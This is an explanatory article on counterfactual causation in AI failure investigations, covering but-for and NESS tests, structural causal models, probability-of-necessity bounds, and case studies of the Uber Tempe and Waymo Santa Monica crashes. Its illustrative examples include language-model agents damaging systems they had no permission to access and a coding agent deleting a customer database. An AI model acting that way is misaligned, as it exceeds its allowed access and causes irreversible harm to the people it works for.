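# Counterfactual Causation in Investigations of AI System Failures

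## What it means to say a different design would have prevented a failure

Counterfactual causation is the view that one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. Accident investigators, engineers and courts use it when machines fail, and they now apply it to AI systems, such as automated cars that hit people and language-model agents (programs in which a language model chooses and carries out a series of actions on a computer) that damage systems they had no permission to access. They usually want to know whether a different design would have prevented the failure, for example whether the car would have stopped if its software had braked for objects it could not classify, or whether the agent would have avoided the damage if its developer had trained it differently. The answer is a counterfactual claim, a statement about what would have happened in a particular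 case if one specified thing had been different. Nobody can observe directly whether such a claim is true, because the failure happened only once, under one design.

Halpern and Pearl, in *Causes and Explanations*, trace the idea to David Hume, who wrote in 1748 that when one object causes another, "if the first object had not been, the second never had existed". The best-known modern version is David Lewis's 1973 theory. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation*, Lewis later revised it fairly radically after doubts about how it handled pre-emption, which also arises among AI agents.

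### What the claim has to settle

The claim "a different design would have prevented the crash" has four parts, most of which the sentence leaves out: the outcome, the altered design, what the investigator holds fixed, and the evidence for what would have followed. Suppose an automated car hits a cyclist at night. A car that brakes half a second sooner may still hit her, but at a speed she survives, so the same change can prevent the death without preventing the collision. Until someone names the outcome, the claim is neither true nor false. The altered design must also be specific, such as "the same car, with software that brakes for any object in its path" rather than "better perception."

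An investigator would normally hold fixed the cyclist's path, the light, the road surface and the car's speed up to the moment when the two designs start to behave differently. It is harder to decide what to hold fixed after that, because the cyclist might have swerved on seeing the car slow down. *How Can Driving World Models Do Counterfactual Prediction?* (Zhang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) holds other road users to predetermined movements, but justifies this only for the second or so after the car changes its action. Drivers need about that long to perceive and react, so other road users have little time to respond. That justification does not extend to what would have happened five seconds later.

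The log rarely contains evidence of what would have happened with a different design. *Computer-Based Simulation*, a chapter on the investigation of incidents, separates reconstruction, which explains what happened, from causal analysis, which explains why. It also warns that analysts using interactive simulations can be swayed by the animation into unwarranted interpretations. To infer what another car would have done from what this car did, an investigator needs some model of how car, road and cyclist together produce the result, and people then tend to argue about that model instead.

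### The but-for test and where it breaks

The but-for test counts something as a cause if the outcome would not have happened without it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causation in the Law*, this is by far the dominant explicit test of factual causation in English and American law, in both tort and criminal cases. It also fits how people judge causes. *Counterfactual simulation in causal cognition* (Gerstenberg, 2024) describes an experiment with animated billiard-like balls. One group judged whether ball A caused ball B to go through a gate, and another judged whether B would have missed the gate without A. Across 18 animations, the two groups' answers correlated at 0.96.

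The but-for test gives the wrong answer when a failure is overdetermined, meaning that it has more causes than it needs. Suppose a technician is standing inside a robot's safety cage when two planning agents, each unaware of the other, both order the arm to start. Either order is enough to injure her, so she would still be injured if only one were given. By the but-for test, neither order caused the injury, which is absurd.

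In cases of pre-emption, one cause produces the failure before a backup cause can. Suppose a coding agent deletes a customer database at noon, and another agent, working from the same mistaken instruction, is due to delete it at 12:05. Without the first agent, the company would still have lost its database, so under the but-for test the first agent did not cause the loss. Investigators can avoid this result by describing the outcome more precisely, as a deletion at noon. But then anything that shifts the time of a loss by a minute counts as one of its causes, which includes far more than most investigators want.

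Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, both computer scientists, repaired the test with structural causal models. A structural causal model is a set of equations that give the value of each variable from its causes and from background chance. The equals sign works like an assignment in a computer program: the right-hand side fixes the left, and never the reverse. An intervention sets one variable to a chosen value and lets everything downstream of it follow, which in practice means striking out that variable's equation and writing a constant in its place. For the lost database the equations are short:

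- The first deletion goes through if the first agent acts.
- The second deletion goes through if the second agent acts and the database still exists.
- The company loses its data if either deletion goes through.

*A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (Halpern 2015) contains the simplest version of the repair. To test whether something was an actual cause, meaning a cause of this particular event, an investigator may hold other variables fixed, but only at the values they really had. In the deletion case, the second agent's deletion never went through. If we hold that fact fixed and remove the first agent's act, the data survives, so the first agent's act was a cause. If we instead remove the second agent's act, the data is still gone no matter which other variables we hold at their real values, so that act was not a cause. In the robot cage case, the definition gives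 a slightly odd but workable result. Removing one order changes nothing, while removing both prevents the injury, so the two orders together are the cause and each is part of it.

Du and Chen (2026), in *Audita*, apply this definition to groups of AI agents and machines. Their system first discards any command whose effect never reached the outcome. This step handles pre-emption without a counterfactual. The system then grades each remaining command from 0 to 1. If two commands would each have been enough to produce the outcome, each gets one half. The grades are not shares of the blame and need not add up to 1.

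Lawyers reached a similar account in a different way. Under the NESS test (short for "necessary element of a sufficient set"), a condition is a cause if it belonged to a set of actual conditions that was sufficient for the outcome but would not have been sufficient without it. *Once More into the Bramble Bush* (Wright, 2001) illustrates the test with two fires and a house. If the fires merge and burn the house down, each belongs to a sufficient set that leaves out the other, so both are causes. If one fire arrives first and destroys the house, the other is not a cause, because its set would be sufficient only if the house were still standing when it arrived. The same reasoning distinguishes the two orders in the cage from the two deletions. It also covers a 1904 case in which 26 mill owners each put a trivial amount of sewage into a creek. No single discharge was necessary or sufficient to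 ruin the plaintiff's land, but each was needed to complete some sufficient set of discharges.

In *Cause, Responsibility, and Blame* (2014), Halpern objects that NESS relies on an everyday understanding of what counts as a sufficient condition, whereas structural equations leave far less room for doubt. *Moral Responsibility for AI Systems* (2023) also finds faults in NESS. However, every verdict from structural equations holds only relative to a model, and two closely related models of the same accident can give different causes. Halpern regards this as an advantage because it moves the debate to which model describes the world better. The definition of causation is also still unsettled. Beckers's *Causal Sufficiency and Actual Causation* (2021) calls the Halpern and Pearl definitions by far the most influential, notes that dozens of papers try to improve on Pearl's account, and sets out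 twelve formal definitions, one of which is equivalent to Halpern's latest. But Du and Chen prove that their test and NESS coincide for the incident models in their own study, so the choice between them matters less in practice than the literature might suggest.

These repairs correct the attribution of causes, but removing something they identify as a cause would not necessarily have prevented the harm. The coding agent caused the loss of the database, even though a more careful agent would not have saved it. The same problem arises with safeguards. Suppose a car's detector misses a pedestrian and its brakes, unknown to anyone, have failed too. Fixing only one of them would not save the pedestrian. Courts are more lenient here than with overdetermining acts. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they mostly impose no liability when several omissions would each have sufficed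 for the harm. A claim about prevention is therefore still a but-for claim, and an investigator has to look for a backup cause before making one.

### Computing what would have happened

Pearl's method for computing a counterfactual has three steps, called abduction, action and prediction. As *A Causal Framework for Decomposing Spurious Variations* (2023) describes them, abduction updates the background conditions with the evidence, action changes the equation for the variable in question, and prediction computes the result from the changed equations and the updated background. *Spatio-Temporal Graphical Counterfactuals* (2024) works through an example with three variables, recast here as an invented crash. X1 is how wet the road is, X2 is how late the car brakes and X3 is how hard it hits, all in arbitrary units. The U terms are background conditions that nobody measured.

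- X1 = U1
- X2 = 0.5 × X1 + U2
- X3 = 0.7 × X1 + 0.4 × X2 + U3

The record of the crash gives X1 = 0.5, X2 = 1 and X3 = 1.5. Working backwards, U1 must be 0.5, U2 must be 1 − 0.25 = 0.75, and U3 must be 1.5 − 0.35 − 0.4 = 0.75. That is the first step, and U3 now carries whatever made this impact worse than wetness and late braking can explain: worn tyres, perhaps, or a slope. For the second step, take a design that brakes with no delay, so strike out the equation for X2 and set X2 to 0. The third step gives X3 = 0.35 + 0 + 0.75 = 1.1. The prompt design would have hit less hard, and it would still have hit. (The paper itself sets X2 to 2, a later braking on this reading, and the same arithmetic gives 1.9.)

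Leaving out the first step changes the question from what would have happened on this drive to what happens on drives in general. Suppose the background terms average zero over all drives. Then X3 also averages zero for a new drive with prompt braking, and the design appears to prevent the failure. But that average ignores the actual tyres or slope on this drive, so it gives the wrong value of X3 here.

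Zhang and colleagues found this error in driving world models, which are learned systems that generate video of how a traffic scene will unfold. Developers often present these models as able to show what would have happened if a car had acted differently. The usual method gives the model a new action and the scene up to some moment, but withholds the rest of the recording. In one case, a red car came out of a side street in the withheld part, and the generated video omitted it. To find the correct outcome, the researchers reran the same world in a simulator with the new action, and the red car still came out. Direct predictions from both models they tested failed to match such reruns, and supplying evidence from the withheld part recovered much of what was missing.

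Even with all three steps in place, the answer depends on the equations. *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021), a machine-learning textbook, stresses that it depends on exactly how the background terms enter them. In the crash above, if U3 multiplies the rest of its equation instead of being added to it, the record requires U3 = 2. Both equations fit the crash perfectly, so the record of that one crash can't show which is right, but prompt braking gives 0.7 under the new equation instead of 1.1.

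Often the evidence does not establish the background conditions, so the result is a probability. One way to estimate it is Gerstenberg's model of human judgement, which runs repeated simulations. Each simulation keeps everything as it was until the imagined course of events diverges from the real one, then adds random noise from that point on. Suppose ball A hits ball B, and B goes through a gate. If B misses the gate in three of four simulations with A removed, the model assigns a 75 percent probability that A caused B to go in.

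### Failing less often, and not failing here

Much of the evidence that companies can offer about a new design is a failure rate. Halpern distinguishes type causality, as in "smoking causes lung cancer", from actual causality, as in the claim that one man's thirty years of smoking gave him his cancer. "This design fails less often" is a claim of the first kind, and inferring from it a claim of the second kind, "this design would not have failed here", is harder than it looks.

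Suppose testers run the actual design and an altered design in a very large number of situations like the one in the accident. They assign the designs to situations at random, so the assignment is independent of the background conditions. The actual design fails in 40 percent of its situations and the altered design in 10 percent. What is the chance that the altered design would have prevented the failure that occurred?

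Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, call this quantity the probability of necessity: the probability that the failure would not have occurred without the factor, given that both occurred. Write p1 for the failure rate of the actual design and p0 for that of the altered one. Under random assignment the probability of necessity lies between these limits:

- lower bound: max(0, (p1 − p0) / p1)
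- upper bound: min(1, (1 − p0) / p1)

With rates of 40 and 10 percent, the lower bound is 0.30 / 0.40, or 75 percent. The formula for the upper bound gives 0.90 / 0.40, which is more than one, so the bound is 100 percent.

More testing would not narrow that range, since the calculation already treats both rates as exactly known. The rates don't determine how often both designs would fail in the same situation. The test ran only one design in each situation, so nobody saw what the other would have done. The table shows two possible sets of outcomes for both designs across 100 situations, each of which matches the test results exactly.

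| What would happen in the situation | Greatest overlap | No overlap |
|---|---|---|
| Both designs fail | 10 | 0 |
| Only the actual design fails | 30 | 40 |
| Only the altered design fails | 0 | 10 |
| Neither fails | 60 | 50 |
| Share of the actual design's 40 failures that the altered design prevents | 75% | 100% |

The gap closes if we assume monotonicity, which here means that the altered design never fails in a situation where the actual design would have succeeded. That puts a zero in the third row, which leaves only the middle column, and the probability of necessity is exactly 75 percent. This is the lowest possible figure, even though the assumption favours the new design, because all ten of the new design's failures must then be cases in which the old design failed too. The assumption is plausible for a thicker bolt of the same steel. Rates from a randomised test cannot establish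 it, but they can refute it if the altered design fails more often overall.

If the actual design fails 90 percent of the time and the altered one 60 percent, the probability that the altered design would have prevented this particular failure is between 33 and 44 percent. The altered design is a real improvement, but more likely than not it would have failed in this case too. Courts have often treated a doubled risk as a criterion for legal responsibility. The lower bound explains this choice, because when the actual design's failure rate is more than twice the altered design's, the probability of necessity must exceed one half.

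All of this assumes random assignment, and Tian and Pearl show how much can change without it. In their invented lawsuit over a drug, 16 in 1,000 patients die when an experiment gives them the drug and 14 in 1,000 die without it, so the lower bound is only 12.5 percent. When patients choose for themselves, 2 in 1,000 users and 28 in 1,000 non-users die. Together, the figures imply that a patient who chose the drug and died would certainly have lived without it, because the terminally ill had all avoided it. Operators of AI systems also choose where to use them, and a company that sends its newest software to the easiest streets first will collect failure rates that do not fit the simple bounds. Injuries also vary in severity, and *Identifying and bounding the probability of necessity for causes of effects* (2024) extends the method from yes-or-no outcomes to ordered ones.

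### Why learned models are harder than brakes or bolts

Tian and Pearl note that their reasoning suits the diagnosis of physical devices, where the background terms stand for fixed but unknown characteristics. A bolt with a hidden flaw, for example, has the same flaw under any load. Much less is fixed in a learned model, whose behaviour comes from training on data rather than from rules that engineers wrote.

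Language models are the clearest case. They produce text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, normally drawing each token at random from probabilities that depend on all the text before it. The same model, run twice from the same point, may delete a file the first time and leave it alone the second. The background condition that Pearl's first step has to recover is therefore a series of random draws. *Gumbel Counterfactual Generation From Language Models* (Ravfogel, Svete and colleagues, 2024) points out that two causal models can agree on every probability, under every intervention, and still give different answers about what a particular text would have been. A single-case claim about a language model therefore needs an extra assumption about how the random draws of the actual run carry over to the imagined one.

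Because a model's output depends on the whole context, it is hard to change only one thing. An engineer can replace a bolt and leave the rest of a bridge as it was, but changing one sentence early in an agent's instructions may shift the probabilities of every later token, including those with no obvious connection to the sentence. Changes to the model itself spread in the same way. Ravfogel and colleagues tested several techniques meant to alter one narrow aspect of a model's behaviour and found wide-ranging side effects. An edit aimed at gender, for example, changed unrelated completions. Monotonicity is hard to defend for such a system because retraining that removes one failure may well introduce another in a situation the old model handled correctly. An investigator who has only the two failure rates is therefore usually left with the full range.

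Language models also lack the kind of specification that lets an engineer calculate, from a brake's rated force, what the brake would have done on a wet road. *Efficient Discovery of Actual Causality using Abstraction-Refinement* (Rafieioskouei and Bonakdarpour, 2024) computes actual causes for a neural network, but the network controls a toy car that has to climb out of a valley. The car has a position, a velocity, three possible actions and known equations of motion, and the method needs either a formal description of the system or a set of recorded runs. No comparable description exists for a language model working on the open internet, so the only way to learn what it would have done with a different input is to run it on that input.

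How much a replay can prove depends on how exactly the run can be repeated. Du and Chen can repeat a run exactly only if they fix the model's weights (the numbers it learned in training), the random seeds and the software environment, and run one replay at a time on an otherwise idle server. For a model that a company hosts and serves to many customers at once, they use repeated replays and a confidence interval instead. *Causal Agent Replay* (2026) uses a statistical method from the start. It returns an agent to one step of a failed run, draws that step again under the same random policy, and compares how often the run then fails. Because the comparison starts from the situation in which the agent went wrong, it is much closer to the case than any average over a fleet. But it still compares two rates. If the run fails 40 percent of the time without the change and 10 percent with it, the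 chance that the change would have prevented the original failure is again anywhere from 75 to 100 percent.

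## The Uber crash in Tempe: running other designs on the recorded data

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a Volvo XC90 that Uber was using to test automated driving hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across Mill Avenue in Tempe, Arizona. Uber's Advanced Technologies Group had fitted the car with a driving system that was still under development, and an operator sat behind the wheel to take over if it failed. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates transport accidents but does not assign fault or liability, took 20 months to report. NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the crash from recorded data and gives the results of running two other designs on that data.

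### The last six seconds

The car's sensors detected Herzberg early enough. Radar picked her up 5.6 seconds before impact, when the car was about 350 feet (107 metres) away, and the system tracked her until the collision. The system failed because it misclassified her and predicted her path incorrectly.

| Seconds before impact | Event | Recorder |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Operator looks down towards the centre console | Inward-facing fleet camera |
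| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg; system classes her as a vehicle; car is travelling at 44 mph | Driving system log |
| 5.2 | Lidar (laser ranging) detects an unknown object; predicted path is stationary | Driving system log |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | Class switches between vehicle and unknown; predicted path is stationary or along the next lane | Driving system log |
| 2.6 | Class changes to bicycle; predicted path is stationary, then along the next lane | Driving system log |
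| 1.5 | Class changes to unknown, partly in the car's lane; system plans to steer around her | Driving system log |
| 1.2 | Class changes to bicycle, fully in the car's path; system finds a collision imminent and suppresses braking | Driving system log |
| About 1 | Herzberg looks towards the car; operator looks up | Forward-facing and inward-facing fleet cameras |
| 0.2 | Suppression ends; alert sounds; system plans a gradual slowdown | Driving system log |
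| 0.02 | Operator takes the wheel; car is travelling at 39 mph | Driving system log |

Only Uber's log recorded how the system classified Herzberg, and investigators built the timeline from data and a playback that Uber supplied. They could check part of the data against Volvo's factory modules, which had stored their own record of the seconds around the impact. The speed and motion data in the two records agreed. The operator told investigators that she had been using the system's tablet just before the crash, but the tablet's log showed no interaction for the last 19 minutes, and streaming records that police obtained showed her account playing a television show throughout the trip.

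The system predicted an object's path by combining the usual goal for its class with its earlier positions. A vehicle or bicycle in a lane, for example, would normally continue along it. But whenever the class changed, the system discarded the earlier positions. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. As Herzberg walked across the road for more than five seconds, the system treated her as a series of new objects, each standing still or travelling along the next lane. Even the right label might not have been enough, because the design gave pedestrians no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk, although it could predict such a crossing from their motion if it kept the pedestrian label for long enough.

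The system treated a situation as an emergency if avoiding a collision required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared (m/s²) or increasing the braking faster than 5 m/s³. In an emergency, it delayed braking for one second while it checked the hazard or the operator took over. Uber had added this delay because false alarms could make the car brake violently when it didn't need to. The system did not alert the operator when the delay began. If the danger remained after one second, the system braked hard only if braking within its limits would prevent the collision. Otherwise it sounded an alert and slowed the car gradually, as it started to do 0.2 seconds before the car hit Herzberg.

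### What harder braking could have done

A car braking from speed v at a constant deceleration a stops in a distance of v²/2a. When the system recognised the emergency, the car was travelling at 43.2 mph, or 19.3 metres per second, and was about 22 metres from the point of impact, judging by the logged speeds. At the system's limit of 7 m/s², it needed 19.3²/14, or 26.6 metres, to stop, so braking within the limits could no longer stop it in time.

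Police found that the car could brake at an average of 0.92 g on that road, about 9 m/s². This shortens the stopping distance to 20.6 metres, so by this calculation the car could still have stopped just short of Herzberg. But the margin is smaller than the distance the car covered in a tenth of a second, and brakes take time to build up force. The calculation therefore doesn't show that full braking at this point would have prevented the collision.

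Harder braking might still have prevented her death. Removing only the one-second delay would have changed little, because a separate rule prevented hard braking when it could reduce the severity of a collision but not prevent it. The system would have sounded its alert and begun its gradual slowdown a second earlier. To make the car brake hard, an investigator has to remove both the delay and the rule. Even then, the limit on how fast braking could build up would be an obstacle, because the brakes needed 1.4 seconds to go from zero to 7 m/s². The table gives rough impact speeds, calculated from the logged data, for hard braking that starts 1.2 seconds before the original impact.

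| Braking from 1.2 seconds before impact | Approximate speed at the point of impact |
|---|---|
| What happened | 39 mph |
| Both rules removed, both limits kept | 31 to 35 mph |
| Build-up limit raised to 20 m/s³, as Uber later did | 22 to 24 mph |
| 7 m/s² reached instantly | 18 mph |
| 9 m/s² reached instantly | Stops about a metre short |

These figures leave out Herzberg's movement. A car that slowed to 18 mph would have reached the crossing point about 0.4 seconds later than the real one did, and in that time she would have walked roughly another half metre. Whether the car would have missed her depends on her exact path, which matters even more in Volvo's simulation.

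### Volvo's simulation of the factory brakes

The XC90 came with City Safety, a Volvo system that warns of collisions and brakes automatically. Uber had set it to switch off whenever Uber's own system was driving. Volvo simulated what City Safety would have done. The simulation kept the car's known position and speed, and used video from the forward-facing cameras to create 20 variations in Herzberg's walking speed and crossing angle. In the simulation, City Safety detected her at 50 metres, warned the driver 2.5 seconds before impact and braked at 1.4 seconds. With no response from the driver, the car missed her in 17 of the 20 variations, because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 10 mph.

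This does not mean that City Safety had an 85 percent chance of preventing the collision, because Volvo chose the variations to cover a range of movements, and nothing in NTSB's account suggests that Volvo weighted them by likelihood. NTSB states that Herzberg's path lay within the range of simulated crossing angles, but not which variation came closest to it. Volvo also assumed ideal sensors and a pedestrian who walked in a straight line at constant speed. The assumption about sensors is the more generous one, because the real crash began with a failure of perception.

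The simulated speeds are also hard to reconcile with NTSB's description of City Safety. NTSB says the system could avoid or soften collisions with pedestrians at up to 43 mph and could cut the car's speed by up to 28 mph. The car was travelling slightly faster than 43 mph when the simulated braking began, and a cut of 28 mph would have left it at about 15 mph, not under 10 mph. NTSB does not explain the difference.

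A physical test gives some independent support. Thatcham Research, a British vehicle-testing organisation, drove a standard 2017 XC90 at the crash speed towards a motorised dummy pushing a bicycle. The car either avoided the dummy or hit it at a much lower speed. The NTSB concluded that a standard XC90 "might have prevented or at least mitigated" the crash, and the evidence does not seem to support a much stronger claim.

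That conclusion applies to a standard XC90. Uber's test car could not simply have run with City Safety switched on, because Volvo and Uber both told investigators that it was incompatible with Uber's driving system. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module had no mechanism for prioritizing competing commands. Uber solved both problems after the crash by changing its radar frequency and working with Volvo on which system should take priority. The counterfactual design is therefore either a standard XC90 without Uber's system or a test car with engineering work that nobody had yet done.

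### Uber's revised software on the old recording

Engineers can run a new design on a recorded crash in two ways. In open-loop replay, they feed the recorded inputs to the new design, and its actions don't change the inputs that follow. In closed-loop simulation, they run the design in a simulated world that responds to its actions. Volvo's simulation was closed-loop for the car, since braking changed the time at which it reached Herzberg, but Herzberg followed a fixed path whatever the car did.

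Open-loop replay uses real inputs, including the actual street lighting and flaws in the sensor data, so it is well suited to finding out what new software would have recognised from the data the old software received. The recording stops being valid once the new design brakes, because every later frame was recorded from a car that had not braked. If the new design brakes at 2.6 m/s², it is 1.3 metres behind the recorded car after one second and about 5 metres behind after two. The recording then shows Herzberg closer than she would have been, and approaching faster.

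The pedestrian might also have stopped or hurried if she had seen the car slowing. The forward-facing camera shows her looking towards it about a second before impact. A closed-loop simulation can correct the car's position, but its builders have to supply artificial sensor data and a rule for how people react, neither of which is in the log.

Investigators asked Uber how its changes after the crash would have affected the outcome. According to NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report*, one of the supporting documents, Uber ran the sensor data from the crash through a September 2018 version of its software. This version recognised Herzberg as a pedestrian at about 88 metres, 4.5 seconds before the original impact. It predicted that she would cross into the car's path, and it would have begun controlled braking more than 4 seconds before impact. The final report, but not the supporting document,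 states that the braking would have prevented the crash.

Ordinary braking would have stopped the car in time if the new software really recognised Herzberg at the time Uber reported and kept recognising her. Four seconds before impact, the car was about 76 metres away and travelling at 20 metres per second. To stop in that distance, it needed to decelerate at 20²/(2 × 76), or 2.6 m/s², less than 40 percent of what the system allowed. But it is uncertain whether the new software would have kept recognising her. The old software changed its classification of her several times, and a recording can't show whether the new software would have done the same after the first second or so of braking. Neither NTSB document explains how Uber's simulation handled the sensor data after that point.

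Neither document reports a test of replay fidelity, the rate at which an unedited replay agrees with the original run. Uber could have run the March software on the same data and checked whether it reproduced the logged misclassifications. Without this check, an outsider can't tell how much of the improvement came from the new software and how much from differences between a simulation and a moving car.

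The result also does not show which change made the difference. The September version kept an object's earlier positions when its class changed, treated crossing outside a crosswalk as a possible goal, dropped the one-second delay and included other changes that NTSB does not list. Dropping the delay probably had no effect in the re-run, because the software recognised the pedestrian 88 metres away, early enough to avoid an emergency. Engineers could trace by hand the effect of removing the rule that discarded earlier positions, because they had written that rule themselves, but they could not do this for any part of the system that had learned from data.

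A more basic weakness is that Uber revised the software after the crash and then tested it on the same crash. The engineers knew where Herzberg had walked and how the old system had failed. A pass shows that the revision handles the case that prompted it. To test independently whether the software had become better at recognising people on dark roads, Uber would have needed recordings of other night-time crossings that its engineers had not worked from, along with a count of false alarms. Uber did report that false alarms had not increased after it removed the delay, but it was then testing at no more than 25 mph, and the crash happened on a 45 mph road.

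### Several changes, each of which might have been enough

Factory braking or better software might have saved Herzberg. So might an attentive operator, a second operator, closer supervision or her own decision to wait for the car to pass. Many causes pass the but-for test here because the crash required every one of these safeguards to be missing. This is the reverse of overdetermination, where no single cause passes. The evidence is stronger for some of these safeguards than for others.

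The car came out of a curve 3.9 seconds before impact, 243 feet (74 metres) from the crash site, and from there an operator watching the road could have seen Herzberg. NTSB calculated that the operator could have stopped in time if she had braked fully within 1.9 seconds of that point. NTSB appears to have subtracted the 2.1 seconds needed to stop from the time left before impact. That sets too early a deadline, because a braking car takes longer to cover the same distance. The car needed about 22 metres to stop, so it could have travelled 52 metres, or for about 2.6 seconds, before she had to brake.

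A driver with enough time to brake might still not have noticed Herzberg. When police tested visibility at the site, an officer in the car could see a colleague in dark clothing from 637 feet away, but the officer was driving at 5 mph and taking part in a test of whether a pedestrian was visible. In *Death By Uber 4*, the human-factors specialist Marc Green argues that most ordinary drivers would have hit Herzberg, given the low light, her dark clothes and how unexpected it was for someone to walk into the road there. He thinks people supervising a reliable automated car would have done even worse, and concludes that the operator's looking away "had no effect on the outcome."

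Green's conclusion seems too strong, since 2.6 seconds is a useful amount of time and Uber's operators told NTSB that they routinely met jaywalkers. But he is right that the claim depends on who replaces the distracted operator. NTSB imagined an attentive driver, while Green imagines a typical person who has watched the car drive itself around the same loop more than 70 times. Investigators of a later crash, in Santa Monica, also had to choose a substitute driver, and they used a mathematical model of one.

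The claim about a second operator has much less evidence behind it. Until the autumn of 2017, Uber put two people in each car, but the second used a laptop to monitor the car's path and note unusual events. That person might have seen Herzberg and shouted, but it seems more likely that their presence would have discouraged the first operator from watching television. The NTSB did no calculation for this claim and concluded only that removing the second person had taken away a layer of protection.

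Supervision is a similar case. Uber already banned hand-held phones, and NTSB's *Operations Factors Group Chairman's Factual Report* describes posters beside the drivers' lounge with the same message, but enforcement was lacking. Uber had cameras pointed at its operators, and between April 2017 and February 2018 it caught 18 of them breaking the phone policy. It dismissed nine and retrained the other nine. But it seldom checked the video unless someone had reported a problem, and investigators found no sign that anyone had reviewed this operator's recordings. On the night of the crash, she was looking down towards the console for 34 percent of the time the car was moving. NTSB does not report whether she had behaved like this on earlier shifts, but if she had, a single review could have taken her off the road.

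After the crash, Uber installed cameras that sound a chime when an operator looks away for several seconds. If "several" means three, a chime would have sounded about three seconds before impact. By the same braking calculation, the operator would have had roughly 1.7 seconds to look up, see Herzberg and brake fully, which might have been just enough time.

### How NTSB chose a probable cause

The NTSB had to rank these causes, which the but-for test cannot do. It decided that the probable cause was the operator's failure to monitor the road and the driving system because her phone distracted her throughout the trip. It listed Uber's poor risk assessment, weak oversight of operators and lack of measures against automation complacency (the tendency to stop watching a system that rarely fails) as contributing factors. It also listed Herzberg's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by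 drugs, and the Arizona Department of Transportation's insufficient oversight of testing.

The NTSB does not define "probable cause" in the report. Green suspects that it followed a tradition in transport safety of choosing whatever came last before the accident. He points out that this would not single out the operator, because Herzberg stepped into the car's path and the driving software failed in the same few seconds. A preference for causes that involve breaking a rule would not single out the operator either, since Herzberg's crossing was also illegal.

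The NTSB's reasoning about the software suggests a better explanation. The agency treated the driving system as a prototype that everyone should have expected to fail, so safety depended on whatever was there to catch the failures, which on the night of the crash was the operator. On this view, the software's mistakes were background conditions, like the darkness, and the operator's inattention was what went wrong.

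But NTSB treated the operator's inattention as predictable too. It called prolonged distraction "a typical effect of automation complacency" and described people as very poor at monitoring automation. If an expected failure counts as a background condition, hers arguably does too, and the next candidate for main cause is Uber's decision to rely on one unsupervised person. NTSB had the evidence to rank that decision first, and could have done so without changing any of its findings about what would have prevented the crash.

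### The hindsight objection

Some safety researchers distrust counterfactuals in accident investigation altogether. Dekker (2002), in *Reconstructing human contributions to accidents*, warns that investigators easily become "retrospective outsiders", who look back on events that seem to lead to an inevitable outcome and point out where people went wrong. He thinks this explains little and may not prevent a recurrence. Bruce Landsberg, the NTSB's vice chairman, took the kind of view Dekker warns against in a statement attached to the Tempe report. He called the crash "predictable and avoidable" and wrote that the sequence of events "was predictable except for the exact time and place."

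Some evidence suggests that counterfactual thinking makes people more likely to blame individuals. In three studies reported by Moore, Morris and Sim (1998) in *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents and the Human Error Fallacy*, people imagining how accidents could have turned out differently tended to focus on human actions, which led them to remedies that focused too narrowly on changing human behaviour. Van Rooij (2024), in *Counterfactuals and their implications*, similarly criticises aviation accident reports because their statements about what would have prevented the accident often blame individuals.

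Critics also argue that a but-for answer ends the inquiry too early. Even if the operator would have avoided the crash by watching the road, that does not explain why she looked away. Surfing Complexity's *The problem with counterfactuals*, a blog post about software failures, recommends asking how an action made sense to the person at the time. The NTSB's findings on Tempe provide much of the answer. The operator had been around the loop dozens of times with the car driving itself, had little to do, and was rarely checked on by her supervisors.

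*A novel probabilistic approach to counterfactual reasoning in system safety* (Ruiz-Tagle, Lopez-Droguett and Groth, 2022) describes an inquiry that stopped early. After a 2018 gas explosion in Sun Prairie, Wisconsin, two US agencies concluded that the root cause was a failure to request the location of buried pipes before digging. They ended their analysis there, despite evidence of possible errors in locating the pipe and in the digging itself. Ruiz-Tagle and colleagues modelled the accident and found that damage to the pipe could have been highly probable even if the excavators had followed best digging practice.

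Even so, they defend counterfactuals because industries such as gas and aviation can't wait for several disasters before they learn from one, and because any recommendation drawn from a single accident assumes that some change would have made a difference. They answer the critics by applying Pearl's three-step method to a causal model of the system to calculate how likely each proposed change was to prevent the accident, and then comparing the results. The comparison makes it harder to stop at the first but-for cause, though the accuracy of the probabilities depends on the accuracy of the model.

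NTSB examined Uber's software, staffing and management as well as the operator. It sent six recommendations to the federal road safety regulator, the state of Arizona, an association of vehicle administrators and Uber. In its letters, NTSB (2019) described them as "designed to prevent accidents and save lives." They concern safety plans, permits and management systems, and do not include automatic braking or a particular change to the software. NTSB therefore did not recommend most of the changes for which it had simulations, a track test or braking calculations. It offered no comparable evidence that a permit process in Arizona would have kept this car, with this operator, off Mill Avenue.

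## The Waymo collision in Santa Monica: comparison with a modelled human driver

Green and the NTSB disagreed about Tempe partly because they imagined different drivers. When a driverless Waymo car hit a child in Santa Monica, California, on 23 January 2026, Waymo compared the car with a mathematical model of an attentive human driver and claimed that a human would have done worse. The Tempe investigators had instead asked whether another design would have done better.

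### The collision and the two investigations

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026) gives a preliminary account of the collision. At about 8:30 a.m., an unoccupied Jaguar I-Pace that had just dropped off a passenger in front of an elementary school turned left into 24th Street and drove north at 17 mph. Five vehicles were queuing for a stop sign in the opposite lane. A nine-year-old girl got out of the fifth and crossed quickly between it and the Chevrolet Suburban ahead. The Jaguar braked but hit her near its front-right headlight. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. The road was dry and the light was good. The speed limit there was 25 mph, but a 15-mph school zone had ended about 40 feet (12 metres) earlier.

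Waymo's *A commitment to transparency and road safety*, a blog post published five days later, states that the car detected the girl as soon as she began to emerge and slowed from about 17 mph to under 6 mph before hitting her. According to the company's "peer-reviewed model", a fully attentive human driver in the same situation would have hit her at about 14 mph. The NTSB confirms the 17 mph but doesn't mention the impact speed or the human comparison. Waymo's crash report to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal road safety regulator, also gives 6 mph, according to Platform Aeronaut's *NHTSA SGO crash report* (2026), but that figure comes from Waymo too.

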